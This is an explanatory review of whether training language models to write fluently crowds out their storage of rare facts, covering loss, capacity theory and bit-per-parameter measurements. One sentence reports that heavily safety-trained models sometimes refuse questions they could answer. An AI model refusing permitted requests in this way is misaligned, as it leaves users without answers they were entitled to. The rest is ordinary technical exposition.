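# Capacity competition in neural networks: does training for fluency crowd out factual knowledge?

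## The question and the distinctions it needs

Capacity competition is the idea that the different things a neural network learns compete for room inside it. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts those numbers to make the function better at a task. For a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that task is predicting text. The same parameters have to serve for everything the model learns, including how English sentences fit together, what a recipe or a contract usually looks like, and who was born where. Nobody sets some aside for grammar and others for facts. If the number of parameters is fixed, and if most of what improves prediction is knowledge of how text usually reads, then learning to write fluently might leave less room for learning facts.

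That suspicion is easy to state and hard to test, partly because it bundles together several claims that can come apart.

### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the basic training loop. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its error in that context. It repeats this over a vast amount of text.

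The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. If the network gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −log₂ *p* bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, a token with probability 1/1,024 costs ten, and a certain token costs nothing. The loss over a text of *T* tokens is the plain average:

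L = −(1/T) Σₜ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This example treats each word in the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" as one token. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

| Next word | What helps to predict it | Loss without the fact | Loss with the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | grammar, and the habits of biographical writing | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| born | the habits of biographical writing | 3 bits | 3 bits |
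| in | a nearly fixed phrase | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Warsaw | a stored fact about one person | 10 bits | 0.2 bits |

Grammar and general habits of writing narrow the last word down only to a place or a year. A network that has learned only how common each birthplace is in general will spread its probability over many cities, and its average loss on such words will equal the entropy of that distribution. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used this entropy as a "no knowledge" baseline. They trained small models on biographies of invented people and recorded the loss on the words that gave each person's birthplace, employer and other details. A model could get below the baseline only by learning facts about individuals. Their models reached the baseline quickly, stayed there for a while, and only then began to learn who was born where. This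 shows the order in which the models learned general statistics and individual facts, but not whether the two compete for capacity.

The loss formula gives "in" and "Warsaw" equal weight. A model that writes "Marie Curie was born in Paris" has made one high-loss prediction in an otherwise good sentence, and the loss contains no extra penalty for the sentence being false. How much a pattern affects the total loss also depends on how often it occurs. If learning some regularity of English reduces the loss by a hundredth of a bit per token, it reduces the total by ten billion bits over a trillion tokens of training text. Learning a birthplace that comes up a hundred times, at about ten bits each time, reduces the total by about a thousand bits. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of how models lose rare facts, similarly says that the expected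 parameter update from a fact is proportional to how often the fact occurs.

Capacity is the amount of information, in bits, that a network's trained weights can hold about its training data. The size of a fact can also be measured in bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year in which an institution was founded. If the year could be any between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 options, and specifying one takes about 9 bits. Storing it would take two to five parameters, at the two to four bits per parameter that Li takes from earlier measurements. The year can't be stored in many fewer bits, because nothing else in the text implies it. Factual knowledge, in this sense, consists of particular associations that can't be derived from general rules. An exposure is one appearance of such a fact in training, in any wording.

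### Where language ends and knowledge begins

The standard terms for separating language from knowledge of the world come from *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024). Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and statistical regularities of a language. English speakers use it when they say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of facts. In people, the two can fail separately. Some patients with severe aphasia can still play chess after losing nearly all language. Patients with semantic dementia can keep speaking while they lose knowledge such as the fact that pumpkins are typically orange.

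This evidence is about brains, and it doesn't show that a language model keeps the two kinds of competence in separate places. Mahowald and colleagues propose that future models may need separate mechanisms for them.

The distinction also blurs in places that matter for a question about storage. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and the way they combine, as formal competence, and general conceptual knowledge as functional. But there is no obvious point at which knowing that "Warsaw" can follow "born in", which is a matter of language, turns into knowing that it names the capital of Poland, which is a matter of fact. Idioms and odd constructions are also hard to classify. For example, "a days" is ungrammatical but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine, and speakers know thousands of constructions with quirks of this sort. These are part of language, but a learner has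 to pick up many of them one at a time, as with facts about people's birthplaces. Even ordinary syntax shades into meaning. The systematic review *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) found that models do better on purely formal phenomena than on those near the boundary between syntax and semantics.

Fluency is the production of text that reads as natural. It draws on two sets of regularities that may differ enormously in size, so it helps to separate them when asking about capacity.

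Core grammar, the smaller of the two, consists of the compact rules and common word patterns that almost every sentence uses. An experiment by Gulordava and colleagues, which Millière reviews, shows that these rules depend little on particular content. They replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical form, which produced well-formed nonsense, and tested whether language models still preferred the right form of the verb. The models did, with only a small drop in accuracy. A single agreement rule covers any number of nouns and verbs, including combinations that no one has written before.

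Surface statistics are everything beyond core grammar: the long tail of wordings, styles, collocations and formats in a body of text. English speakers say "strong tea" but not "powerful tea". Obituaries, patent claims and football reports each have their own stock phrases. Models even learn where line breaks fall, which isn't part of knowing English. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) uses a single category of "syntactic elements" in its theoretical model, covering word choice, the choice between active and passive, and other variation that doesn't change the meaning. That category is too broad for this question, though reasonable for some purposes, because a writer needs all of core grammar but only some of the surface statistics. A person can write good English without knowing how modem manuals phrase their warnings, but learning this slightly lowers the loss of a model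 trained on next-token prediction.

### Four claims in one

Crowding out, strictly speaking, happens when a network fails to store a fact because the capacity it needed went to something else, and when the network would have stored the fact had that other thing been absent or counted for less. The hypothesis that fluency crowds out facts needs four claims:

1. The limit claim: capacity is limited, and the limit binds.
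2. The priority claim: the training objective rewards frequent regularities more than rare facts.
3. The share claim: linguistic regularities take up a large share of capacity.
4. The rescue claim: a network trained on another objective would keep facts that it now loses.

Every finite network has a limit of some kind. The limit claim is that this limit binds, meaning that the network has no capacity to spare. If a network does have spare capacity, crowding out can't explain why it is bad at facts, though many other things could.

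The priority claim follows fairly directly from how the loss is calculated. But priority depends on how frequent something is and how much it helps prediction, not on whether it is language or fact, so the fact that Paris is the capital of France may well take priority over a rare turn of phrase.

Priority in training does not imply a large share of capacity. Suppose a network can hold a billion bits and core grammar takes ten million of them. The network might learn all of that grammar before it stores a single birthplace, and 99% of its capacity would still be free.

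*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks that learn a mixture of common and rare regression tasks. Each task consists of features of decreasing strength, and a network with room for *N* features does best to keep the *N* with the highest utility, which is the frequency of the task multiplied by the strength of the feature. Suppose one task is a hundred times as common as another. If strength falls with the square of a feature's rank, as in the paper's main experiments, about ten features of the common task take priority over the best feature of the rare one. If strength falls only in proportion to rank, about a hundred do. The same priority rule can therefore give the common task ten times as much room before the rare one gets any, depending on how quickly strength falls with rank.

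Regression tasks are very different from English, but the calculation still shows what would have to support the claim that language takes up a large share of capacity. Core grammar is very useful and probably compact. If language does take up a lot of capacity, the likely reason is that there are a great many surface statistics to learn, and learning each one reduces the loss slightly more than learning the next rare fact would.

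Li writes the parameters of a model as a sum of three parts, N = N_fact + N_proc + N_ling, for facts, procedural skills such as reasoning, and linguistic competence. The framework assumes this split, and Li does not measure the parts separately, so the size of the share in real models remains unknown. One of his results bears on it indirectly. On his account, better training methods pack skills and language into fewer parameters and can free the rest for facts. Yet across 100 openly available models of known date, he found no detectable improvement over time in the recall of obscure facts after accounting for model size. Skills and language may never have taken up much room, or developers may have filled the freed room with something else, such as more code. The result counts somewhat against a strong version of the share claim but does not refute it.

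The rescue claim is the one with practical consequences, but a positive result is easy to over-interpret. Suppose an engineer multiplies the loss on words like "Warsaw" by ten and the model then learns more birthplaces. The change gives facts more weight in the competition for capacity, but it also makes each exposure produce a larger update, which would help even a network with plenty of spare capacity. Checking the loss on other text can separate the two explanations. In a full network, the new facts must displace something, so that loss should rise. If nothing else gets worse, the network probably already had spare capacity.

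### Other reasons for a missing fact

When a model cannot say where someone was born, crowding out is only one candidate explanation. It has at least three rivals.

The fact may have come up too seldom. In the experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, the period during which models knew no individual facts grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. Anyone who stopped training during that period would have found a network with no facts in it, and might have concluded wrongly that it had no room for them. Huang and colleagues draw the relevant contrast with a standard formula for how loss depends on the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

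L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to data. More training text shrinks the last term towards zero, but only a larger network shrinks the middle term. A model may therefore lack a fact because it is undertrained (the last term) or because it is too small (the middle term). However, Huang and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether the formula holds with unlimited data.

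Repeating a fact more often will not show whether the model failed to learn it because other text crowded it out or because it appeared too rarely in training. Repetition addresses both problems, since it gives the network more to learn from and also raises the fact's priority. A better test is to remove competing text while keeping the number of exposures to the fact fixed. If the model then learns the fact, the competing text was crowding it out. If the problem was too few exposures, removing that text should make little difference.

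Interference is a separate problem in which the network learns a fact and later updates for other data overwrite it, whether or not the network is full. Zucchet and colleagues took models that had learned facts about one set of people and trained them on new people. Performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones, so the old facts were not being replaced by an equal quantity of new facts. Mixing some of the old biographies back into training only partly restored performance. With interference, how much the network forgets depends on the order and spacing of the training text. If better spacing alone preserves the fact, with the same network size and the same text, then a lack of capacity did not cause the forgetting.

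In practice, interference and crowding out can be hard to separate, because crowding out may happen through interference. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for stretches of training and then reintroduced it in a batch, keeping its overall frequency constant. Narrow networks learned a little of the task each time and lost it again as training on the common tasks resumed, while wider networks kept more of it between batches. According to their analysis, common tasks keep producing strong updates until the network has finished learning them, and a narrow network never finishes. So a network repeatedly learning and forgetting a fact is not, alone, evidence against competition for capacity. It would also have to be shown that a network with spare capacity forgets the fact in the same way.

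Finally, the network may have stored the fact but fail to produce it, in which case the fact has not been crowded out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions, without the passage. For instance, a model may be able to say that Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which band played its first show there. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. Letting the models reason before answering recovered many of these.

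Small models, by contrast, lack many of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Crowding out could explain why these facts are missing, but so could too few exposures to them in training. Crowding out also remains possible for facts much more obscure than those in Wikipedia, which the test did not cover.

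A stored fact can stay hidden in other ways. Badhe and colleagues point out that common methods of generating text discard improbable words, which may include the right answer to an obscure question. Li notes that models with heavy safety training sometimes refuse questions they could answer. In all these cases, researchers can look for the fact by supplying the original context, offering a list of answers, or examining the network's internal states. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses the last method, and defines hidden knowledge as the case in which some function of a model's internals ranks candidate answers more accurately than any function of its outputs. If any of these methods reveals a fact, the network had room for it. A fact that was crowded out should not turn up under any of them, and the loss on "Warsaw" should stay at about the level that general statistics about birthplaces would give.

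## Theory: how a learner with limited capacity divides it

Suppose a learner can store only a fixed number of bits and uses them to make its average loss as low as possible. Three recent papers prove which regularities it should store in versions of this problem, and they largely agree on what takes priority. They reveal much less about how much room language takes, because none of them treats language and facts as separate items in the same limited store. A small invented example that does so shows that the answer depends on a quantity none of the theorems provides.

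### Syntax, facts and the length of a description

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* starts from the link between prediction and compression. A technique called arithmetic coding turns a model's probabilities into a compressed file, and the length of that file in bits is almost exactly the model's total loss on the text. Anyone who wants to unpack the file also needs the model. A complete description of a text therefore has two parts, which is why information theorists call it a two-part code:

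length of description = bits that specify the model + bits that specify the text, given the model

A more elaborate model lengthens the first part and shortens the second. The Kolmogorov structure function records the best available trade. For a text X and a budget of c bits, it is

h_X(c) = min { −log₂ P_M(X) : K(M) ≤ c }

where P_M(X) is the probability that model M gives to the text, and K(M) is the length of the shortest program that specifies M. In words, it is the lowest total loss that any model within the budget can reach.

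The paper illustrates this with a string of zeros and ones in three segments. The digits in the first segment alternate, the second has a subtler pattern involving the prime numbers, and the third is random. A model with very few bits can capture the alternation. Once it has enough bits for a program that generates primes, its loss drops again. It can use further bits only to memorise the random segment, almost digit by digit. The paper argues that language behaves similarly, with many more steps. As capacity grows, a model captures syntax first because it recurs in every sentence, then widely repeated facts, and then rarer ones. This is an analogy, since no program can compute the structure function in general. The theorems apply to the Syntax-Knowledge model, a simplified account of how text is produced.

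In that model, a sentence combines a piece of knowledge with a way of expressing it. The ways of expressing things come from n_s sets of syntax parameters, with d_syn numbers in each, and this stock stays the same size however long the text grows. Knowledge comes from a Pitman–Yor process, a random procedure that keeps producing new items while repeating old ones, mostly the popular ones. Statisticians usually describe it as a restaurant. When the n-th customer arrives and K tables already have people at them, the customer

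- joins a table of N_k people with probability (N_k − δ)/(n − 1 + β), or
- opens a new table with probability (β + δK)/(n − 1 + β).

Each table stands for a cluster of knowledge, and each customer for a sentence that draws on it. New customers are more likely to join crowded tables, so a few clusters become very common and most stay rare. The number β matters mainly at the start. The discount δ, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how readily new tables open. (The paper calls it α, but α has another meaning below.) After N sentences, the number of tables is of order N^δ.

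A learner that starts out ignorant of the syntax and the facts predicts worse than one that knows them, and the difference in loss is its redundancy. The paper proves that the best possible learner has a redundancy per sentence of at most the order of

d_knw / N^(1−δ) + n_s·d_syn / N

where d_knw is the number of parameters for one cluster of knowledge. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors.

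The syntax term comes from learning a fixed list of n_s·d_syn numbers. This adds an amount to the total loss that barely grows with the amount of text, so the average over N sentences shrinks like 1/N. The knowledge term shrinks more slowly because the number of knowledge clusters keeps growing. Learning about N^δ of them adds about d_knw·N^δ to the total loss, or d_knw/N^(1−δ) per sentence. If δ is 0.5, a hundred times more text cuts the syntax term a hundredfold and the knowledge term only tenfold. The paper's comparison of loss curves on web text and artificial data implies that δ is roughly 0.67 to 0.74 for web text. At those values, a hundred times more text cuts the knowledge term by a factor of only three to five.

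So a learner in this model picks up syntax faster than facts, which supports the priority claim. But the same formula counts against the share claim, because the total amount of syntax to learn levels off while the total amount of knowledge grows without limit. Syntax therefore makes up a smaller and smaller part of what there is to learn.

That conclusion follows from treating syntax as fixed in size, which is reasonable for core grammar but doubtful for surface statistics. The paper justifies its growing store of knowledge partly by Heaps' law, the observation that a text's vocabulary keeps growing as the text gets longer. Vocabulary is part of language, so some of language seems to belong in the growing store too. The paper also treats the choice between two wordings of the same fact as randomness that a model gains nothing by memorising, unless people quote one wording so widely that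 it becomes a regularity. Surface statistics consist of many such regularities, most of them weak.

A second theorem, about model size, introduces competition for capacity, and the paper leaves syntax out of it because models learn syntax so much faster. But something learned quickly can still take many bits to store. A model would also learn a large set of rules early if they helped in every sentence.

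What remains is competition of facts with facts. The learner has C bits and knows how often each cluster of knowledge comes up. It gives m_i bits to cluster i, which has frequency p_i, so as to minimise

Σ p_i·D_i(m_i), subject to Σ m_i ≤ C

where D_i(m_i) is the loss that remains on cluster i. The paper assumes that this loss falls exponentially as m_i grows. At the optimum, one more bit lowers the expected loss by the same amount, λ, on every cluster that has any bits at all. A cluster whose first bit would bring less than λ gets nothing. The learner therefore stores facts in order of frequency down to a cut-off, and the number of clusters above the cut-off grows in proportion to C. An appendix on fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, does warn that learning an unfamiliar syntax may use up limited capacity and cause forgetting, but no theorem in the paper derives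 this.

### The value of one more bit

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, model a set of facts and ordinary text as sharing one limited capacity. They compare training to packing a knapsack, where the best packing takes the items with the most value per unit of space. Their idealised learner has capacity M, meaning the trained model can carry at most M bits of information about the data. Among all learning algorithms that respect this limit, it has the lowest expected loss, F(M). The marginal value of capacity for some kind of data is the fall in expected loss from giving that data one more bit, which is the downward slope on a graph of F.

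They begin with facts alone. Each fact has a set of contexts, such as several ways of asking for a person's birth year, and one correct answer. The answers are random and independent of each other, and specifying all of them takes H_tot bits. Every fact comes up with the same probability p. The theorem is that

F(M) = C + p·max(H_tot − M, 0)

where C is now the loss that remains when the learner knows every fact.

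The proof first shows that no learner can beat the formula. If a model holds m_i bits about an answer that takes H_i bits to specify, its expected loss on that fact is at least H_i − m_i, and because the answers are independent, the m_i can't add up to more than M. Gu and colleagues then describe a learner that matches the formula. It stores all the answers with probability M/H_tot and otherwise stores none, so it holds M bits on average, and its average loss is exactly what the formula gives. With facts alone, each extra bit of capacity therefore lowers the minimum loss by p until the model can store every fact.

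Now let a share r of the training tokens, the mixing ratio, come from these facts and the rest from web text. If the learner gives m bits to the facts, its loss is

r·F_facts(m) + (1 − r)·F_web(M − m)

Moving one bit of capacity from web text to facts lowers the loss by r·p and raises it by (1 − r) times the marginal value of web text. Web text has diminishing returns because the learner stores its most useful regularities first. A small learner still has very useful regularities left to store, so it stores no facts. As capacity grows, the marginal value of web text falls until it equals r·p/(1 − r). From that point, every additional bit goes to facts until the learner has stored them all. After that, additional bits go to web text again. Physicists call such an abrupt change a phase transition. A learner may therefore store none of a fact dataset that would easily fit into its capacity.

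To find where the change happens, Gu and colleagues assume that the loss on web text follows a power law, F_web(M) = C′ + A·M^(−α). The exponent α plays the same role here as in the formula for loss, model size and data in the previous section. The marginal value of web text is then α·A/M^(α+1). Write f = r·p for the frequency of a fact in the whole mixture. When r is small, setting the two marginal values equal gives the threshold frequency:

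f_threshold ≈ α·A / M^(α+1)

A learner of capacity M leaves out any fact rarer than this threshold. Gu and colleagues fitted α = 0.283 to losses on web text. With that value, doubling capacity lowers the threshold by a factor of 2^1.283, or about 2.4, and learning facts ten times rarer takes about six times the capacity. (Their training runs gave an exponent of 1.152 instead of the predicted 1.283, so doubling capacity lowers the threshold by a factor of about 2.2.) Since f is a proportion, training for longer on the same mixture doesn't change it. The theory therefore predicts that a fact below the threshold will stay unlearned even after very many exposures.

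This derivation shows crowding out in the strict sense, because the same learner would store the facts if the web text were absent. But it doesn't identify fluency as the cause. Web text contains grammar, stock phrases and a huge number of facts, and the theorem summarises all of it in one curve. The curve's power-law shape doesn't reveal what the curve contains, since *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* derives a power law in its size theorem from facts alone, with no syntax in the model. Rare facts could mostly be crowded out by more common facts.

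### The same ranking inside a small network

Huang and colleagues count features instead of bits. The utility from the previous section is π_k·λ_kj, where π_k is the frequency of the task and λ_kj is the strength of the feature. A network of width W compresses its input into W numbers, so it keeps W directions of the input space and discards the rest. Its loss on a task is the total strength of the task's features that it has discarded. Because all the features lie at right angles to one another, the total loss is the sum of the task losses, each weighted by the frequency of its task. The network minimises this total by keeping the W features with the highest utility. Keeping blends of features would do no better, by Ky Fan's maximum principle, a standard result in linear algebra.

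This ranking also fixes the width at which a rare feature gets a place. Let the common tasks have features with utilities μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₃ and so on, and let a network of width W hold the best W of them. Now rotate the weakest of these directions by an angle θ towards a rare feature with frequency π_r and strength λ_r. The loss changes by

ΔL = (μ_W − π_r·λ_r)·sin²θ

If the rare feature has less utility than the weakest common one, every rotation towards it raises the loss, and training on the mixture will tend to reverse the move. The critical width is the first at which this stops being true:

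W_crit = min { W : μ_W ≤ π_r·λ_r }

As in the previous section's example, a slower fall in the utilities of the common features means that the network must be much wider.

Priority depends on more than frequency. When Huang and colleagues also varied the complexity of the tasks, some features of the rarest task took priority over weaker features of more frequent tasks.

The three derivations have different subjects, but in each of them the exponent of the threshold is one more than the exponent of the remaining loss.

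| Derivation | Limited resource | What competes | Remaining loss falls as | Threshold frequency falls as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, size theorem | C bits | facts with other facts | C^−(1/δ − 1) | C^−(1/δ) |
| Gu and colleagues | M bits | a set of facts with web text | M^−α | M^−(α + 1) |
| Huang and colleagues, if utility falls as 1/j^a | W features | features of all tasks | W^−(a − 1) | W^−a |

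The three analyses shouldn't count as independent evidence, because they all rank items by marginal value and fill the available capacity with the most valuable first. The extra one in the exponent appears because marginal value is the slope of the loss curve. The analyses establish that if a trained network allocates its capacity efficiently, it leaves out rare facts first when capacity is short.

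### A worked example

To illustrate how much capacity fluency takes, suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of grammar rules takes 1,000 bits to store and saves half a bit in every sentence. A fact takes 10 bits to store and saves 10 bits once in ten million sentences.

For each bit of storage used, the grammar saves 0.0005 bits per sentence and the fact saves 0.0000001. Because the grammar saves 5,000 times as much per bit, an efficient learner stores all of it before storing any facts. Suppose the learner can store 2 million bits, which a network of between half a million and a million parameters could hold at the rates that Li uses. It has room for 200,000 facts without the grammar and 199,900 with it, so the grammar displaces 100 facts, or 0.05% of the total.

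The factor of 5,000 doesn't affect that result. If grammar were worth five times as much per bit as a fact, or five million times, it would still displace 100 facts, because the number depends on how much capacity the rules use, not on their value. If there were only 150,000 facts to learn, grammar would displace none. Evidence that language comes first is therefore weak evidence that it crowds out many facts.

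The answer changes if we replace the rule set with a long tail of surface statistics. Suppose each pattern in the tail takes 10 bits to store, the same as a fact. The most useful pattern saves one bit per sentence, and the savings decline with rank. The learner stores patterns until the next one would save less than a fact, so the number it stores depends on how steeply the savings decline.

| Value of a pattern falls as | Patterns in the store | Share of the 200,000 facts displaced |
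|---|---|---|
| 1/rank² | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1/rank^1.283 | about 47,500 | 24% |
| 1/rank | 200,000 | 100% |

The exponent in the middle row comes from the fit by Gu and colleagues, though their figure describes web text as a whole and not surface statistics. In the bottom row, even the 200,000th pattern is worth five times as much per bit as a fact, so the learner stores no facts. It would need more than 10 million bits to store its first fact, and at 20 million bits it would hold a million patterns and a million facts. Depending on the shape of the tail, the same learner, with the same facts and the same top pattern, can lose almost none of its facts to fluency or all of them.

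The two cases also respond differently to a change in the training objective. If training counted grammar for only a tenth as much, the rule set would still be worth 500 times more per bit than a fact, and the learner would keep it. The learner would drop it only if the grammar's weight fell below one five-thousandth, and that would make room for just 100 more facts. In the middle row of the table, counting surface statistics for a tenth as much would cut the stored patterns from about 47,500 to about 7,900 and make room for nearly 40,000 more facts. The rescue claim is therefore far more plausible if facts compete with a long tail of surface patterns than if they compete with core grammar.

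Real facts also have a tail, since some come up every day and others once in a decade. The learner works down both tails to a common cut-off, which is lower when the store is larger. As networks get larger, language takes a growing share of the store if the value of surface patterns falls more slowly with rank than the value of facts, and a shrinking share if it falls faster. The estimate for δ in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* corresponds to an exponent of 1.35 to 1.5 for facts, but it attributes the whole power law of web text to knowledge. None of the three papers estimates the exponent for surface statistics, so theory alone isn't enough to tell which case applies to real networks.

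### Where the assumptions strain

This theory assumes that training finds the best allocation, but gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters, isn't guaranteed to use capacity efficiently. Huang and colleagues analyze the smallest possible case, a single neuron that can point towards a common feature or towards a rare one at right angles to it. If the neuron has turned by a small angle towards the rare feature, G updates from the common task shrink that angle to about e^(−2ηG) of its original size, where η is the size of a training step. With a step of 0.01, about 14% of the angle remains after 100 common updates, and almost none remains after 500. The neuron ends up serving the common task, as it should under the optimal allocation, because updates from that task repeatedly overwrite what it learns from the rare one.

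Wider networks weaken this effect because they can finish learning the common tasks. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined update from those tasks is at most 2√(μ₁·R), where R is the total utility of the common features the network has not yet captured.

Still, training does not fully match the theory. The spacing of exposures would not matter to an ideal learner, but Huang and colleagues found that long gaps made rare tasks harder to retain. Real networks can therefore lose facts that an ideal learner of equal capacity would keep. A network may also have more room for facts than the ideal learner if it fails to discover some useful surface pattern.

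The assumption that facts are independent overstates the capacity needed to store them. Most people born in Warsaw are Polish, so a network that stores a birthplace has already stored most of what it needs to predict a nationality. The bits for the birthplace lower the loss on both facts, so their marginal value is higher than the frequency of the birthplace alone suggests. Related facts take fewer bits to store together than separately, and a network may retain a rare fact because it partly follows from common ones. On the other hand, the formula of Gu and colleagues counts only the bits needed for answers. It assumes that the learner can distinguish all the names, which may also take capacity in a real network. Gu and colleagues also point out that a source such as Wikipedia mixes simple facts with harder material, and that different kinds of knowledge may have different thresholds. Such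 a dataset might show no abrupt change overall, even if each item in it has a threshold.

The most consequential assumption is that language and facts have nothing in common. Gu and colleagues assume that the web text and the fact dataset carry unrelated information, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Huang and colleagues treat different tasks as orthogonal. If a rare feature lay partly within the space of the common ones, the network would capture that part without using extra capacity.

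Language and facts overlap in this way. In the theorem about facts, "Gracie Tessa Howell's birth year is" and "Gracie Tessa Howell came to this world in the year" count as contexts of a single fact, so the learner stores the answer only once. Recognising that the two phrases ask for the same thing requires knowledge of language. Suppose that a network without any grammar had to store each answer separately for three different wordings. Each fact would then take up 30 bits instead of 10, and a store of 2 million bits would hold about 66,700 facts. If the network used 1,000 of those bits for grammar that made the three wordings equivalent, it would hold 199,900. The grammar would take up space that could have held 100 facts, but the network would store about 133,000 more facts overall.

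## Measuring how many facts a network can hold

The theory takes a network's capacity as given. To measure it, experimenters need data whose information content they know exactly, which rules out ordinary text, so most measurements come from networks trained on invented facts or random strings. In most experiments that vary network size, capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but estimates of the rate range from half a bit to about four bits per parameter. It is harder to establish whether real language models ever fill their capacity.

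### Counting bits in invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on biographies of invented people. A program picked each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random from fixed lists, then turned them into English with sentence templates. Because each fact is a random choice from a fixed list, the number of bits needed to store it is known. A birth city picked from 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and all of a person's attributes together take 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

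The network gets credit according to its loss on the words that carry the facts. If it gives the correct city a probability of 1/2, its loss is one bit instead of 7.6, so it has stored 6.6 bits. Over N people the total is

stored bits = N·(log₂ N₀ − L_name) + N·(log₂ S₀ − L_value)

where N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and the two L terms are the average losses per person, in bits, on the name and on the attributes. Even a perfect network can't predict whose biography comes next, so L_name never falls below log₂ N. Dividing the total by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter.

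Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from small correction terms, a network's weights must contain at least this much information. The idea is that weights with only 2^B possible settings can't represent more than 2^B sets of facts. The proof averages over randomly generated datasets, because a designer could build any single dataset into the architecture and need no parameters. The count covers only facts, so it excludes the loss on a phrase like "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" and anything the network learns about the templates.

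The networks followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Networks that needed to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned nearly everything. A million biographies contain about 55 million bits, including the names, so by that rule they need about 30 million parameters. Changing the number of attributes or the length of the answers made little difference.

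With only 100 exposures, the figure fell to 1 bit per parameter. The longer runs showed that those networks could hold twice as much, so a count taken after short training depends on how fast a network learns as well as how much it can hold. Architecture also mattered more in the short runs. Networks built like Meta's LLaMA stored about 1.3 times less than GPT-2 after 100 exposures, but about the same amount after 1,000.

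Allen-Zhu and Li also quantized their trained networks, rounding each weight so that it takes up fewer bits of memory. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 lost almost none of the stored facts, while going to 4 reduced them to about 0.7 bits per parameter. At 8 bits per weight, facts accounted for a quarter of the information the weights could encode.

In the main runs, each exposure to a person's biography used a fresh mix of templates. Networks that instead saw a single fixed biography of each person 1,000 times stored slightly fewer facts. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to the networks wasting capacity on memorising the particular sentences. They infer this cause without measuring it, but surface detail apparently displaced some facts. Fixed wording had a worse effect in their earlier work, where networks trained this way could recite the biographies but could answer almost no questions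 about them.

### Random strings and a full network

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style networks of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random tokens instead of language. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and no rule helps to predict the tokens. If a network can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, it must have memorised the difference.

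As the datasets grew, the total amount each network memorised rose and then levelled off at a maximum that depended on the network's size. Morris and colleagues took this maximum as the network's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for networks trained in 16-bit precision and 3.83 for those trained in 32-bit precision, so doubling the number of bits in each weight increased capacity by only 9%. They call these figures lower bounds because gradient descent may miss better solutions.

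They then turned to real text, where a network can predict a passage well without having memorised it. To separate memorisation from general predictive ability, they compared the network with a reference model trained on far more text. If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the network, the network has 50 bits of what they call unintended memorization, meaning information specific to that passage. If the reference model predicts the passage at least as well as the network, the count is zero.

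Networks trained on small sets of web passages mostly memorized them. Loss on unseen text rose as the dataset approached the network's capacity. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, at roughly 100,000 passages, the loss fell and unintended memorization declined. Morris and colleagues mention the possible explanation that a network without room for each passage has to save space by storing what the passages share.

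The theory of marginal value predicts this, and it looks like general patterns displacing specific details. But unintended memorization is a poor measure of factual knowledge, because it includes typing errors and odd phrasings and excludes any fact the reference model has also learned. It would fall if a network lost a thousand memorized sentences and gained a thousand widely repeated facts.

### Why the constants differ

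The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter has several possible causes. Morris and colleagues describe the lower figure as an estimate made via quantization, but Allen-Zhu and Li measured it on networks trained in 16-bit precision and quantized them only afterwards. The difference in training data is a more likely cause. Every token of a random string counts towards the total, but a network trained on biographies must also learn templates and connect different wordings to the same answer, which the total doesn't include.

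Other estimates are much lower. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it learns the rule behind them. They trained small two-layer networks to memorize random answers and estimated a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter. They counted only the information in the answers, although the networks also had to tell the questions apart.

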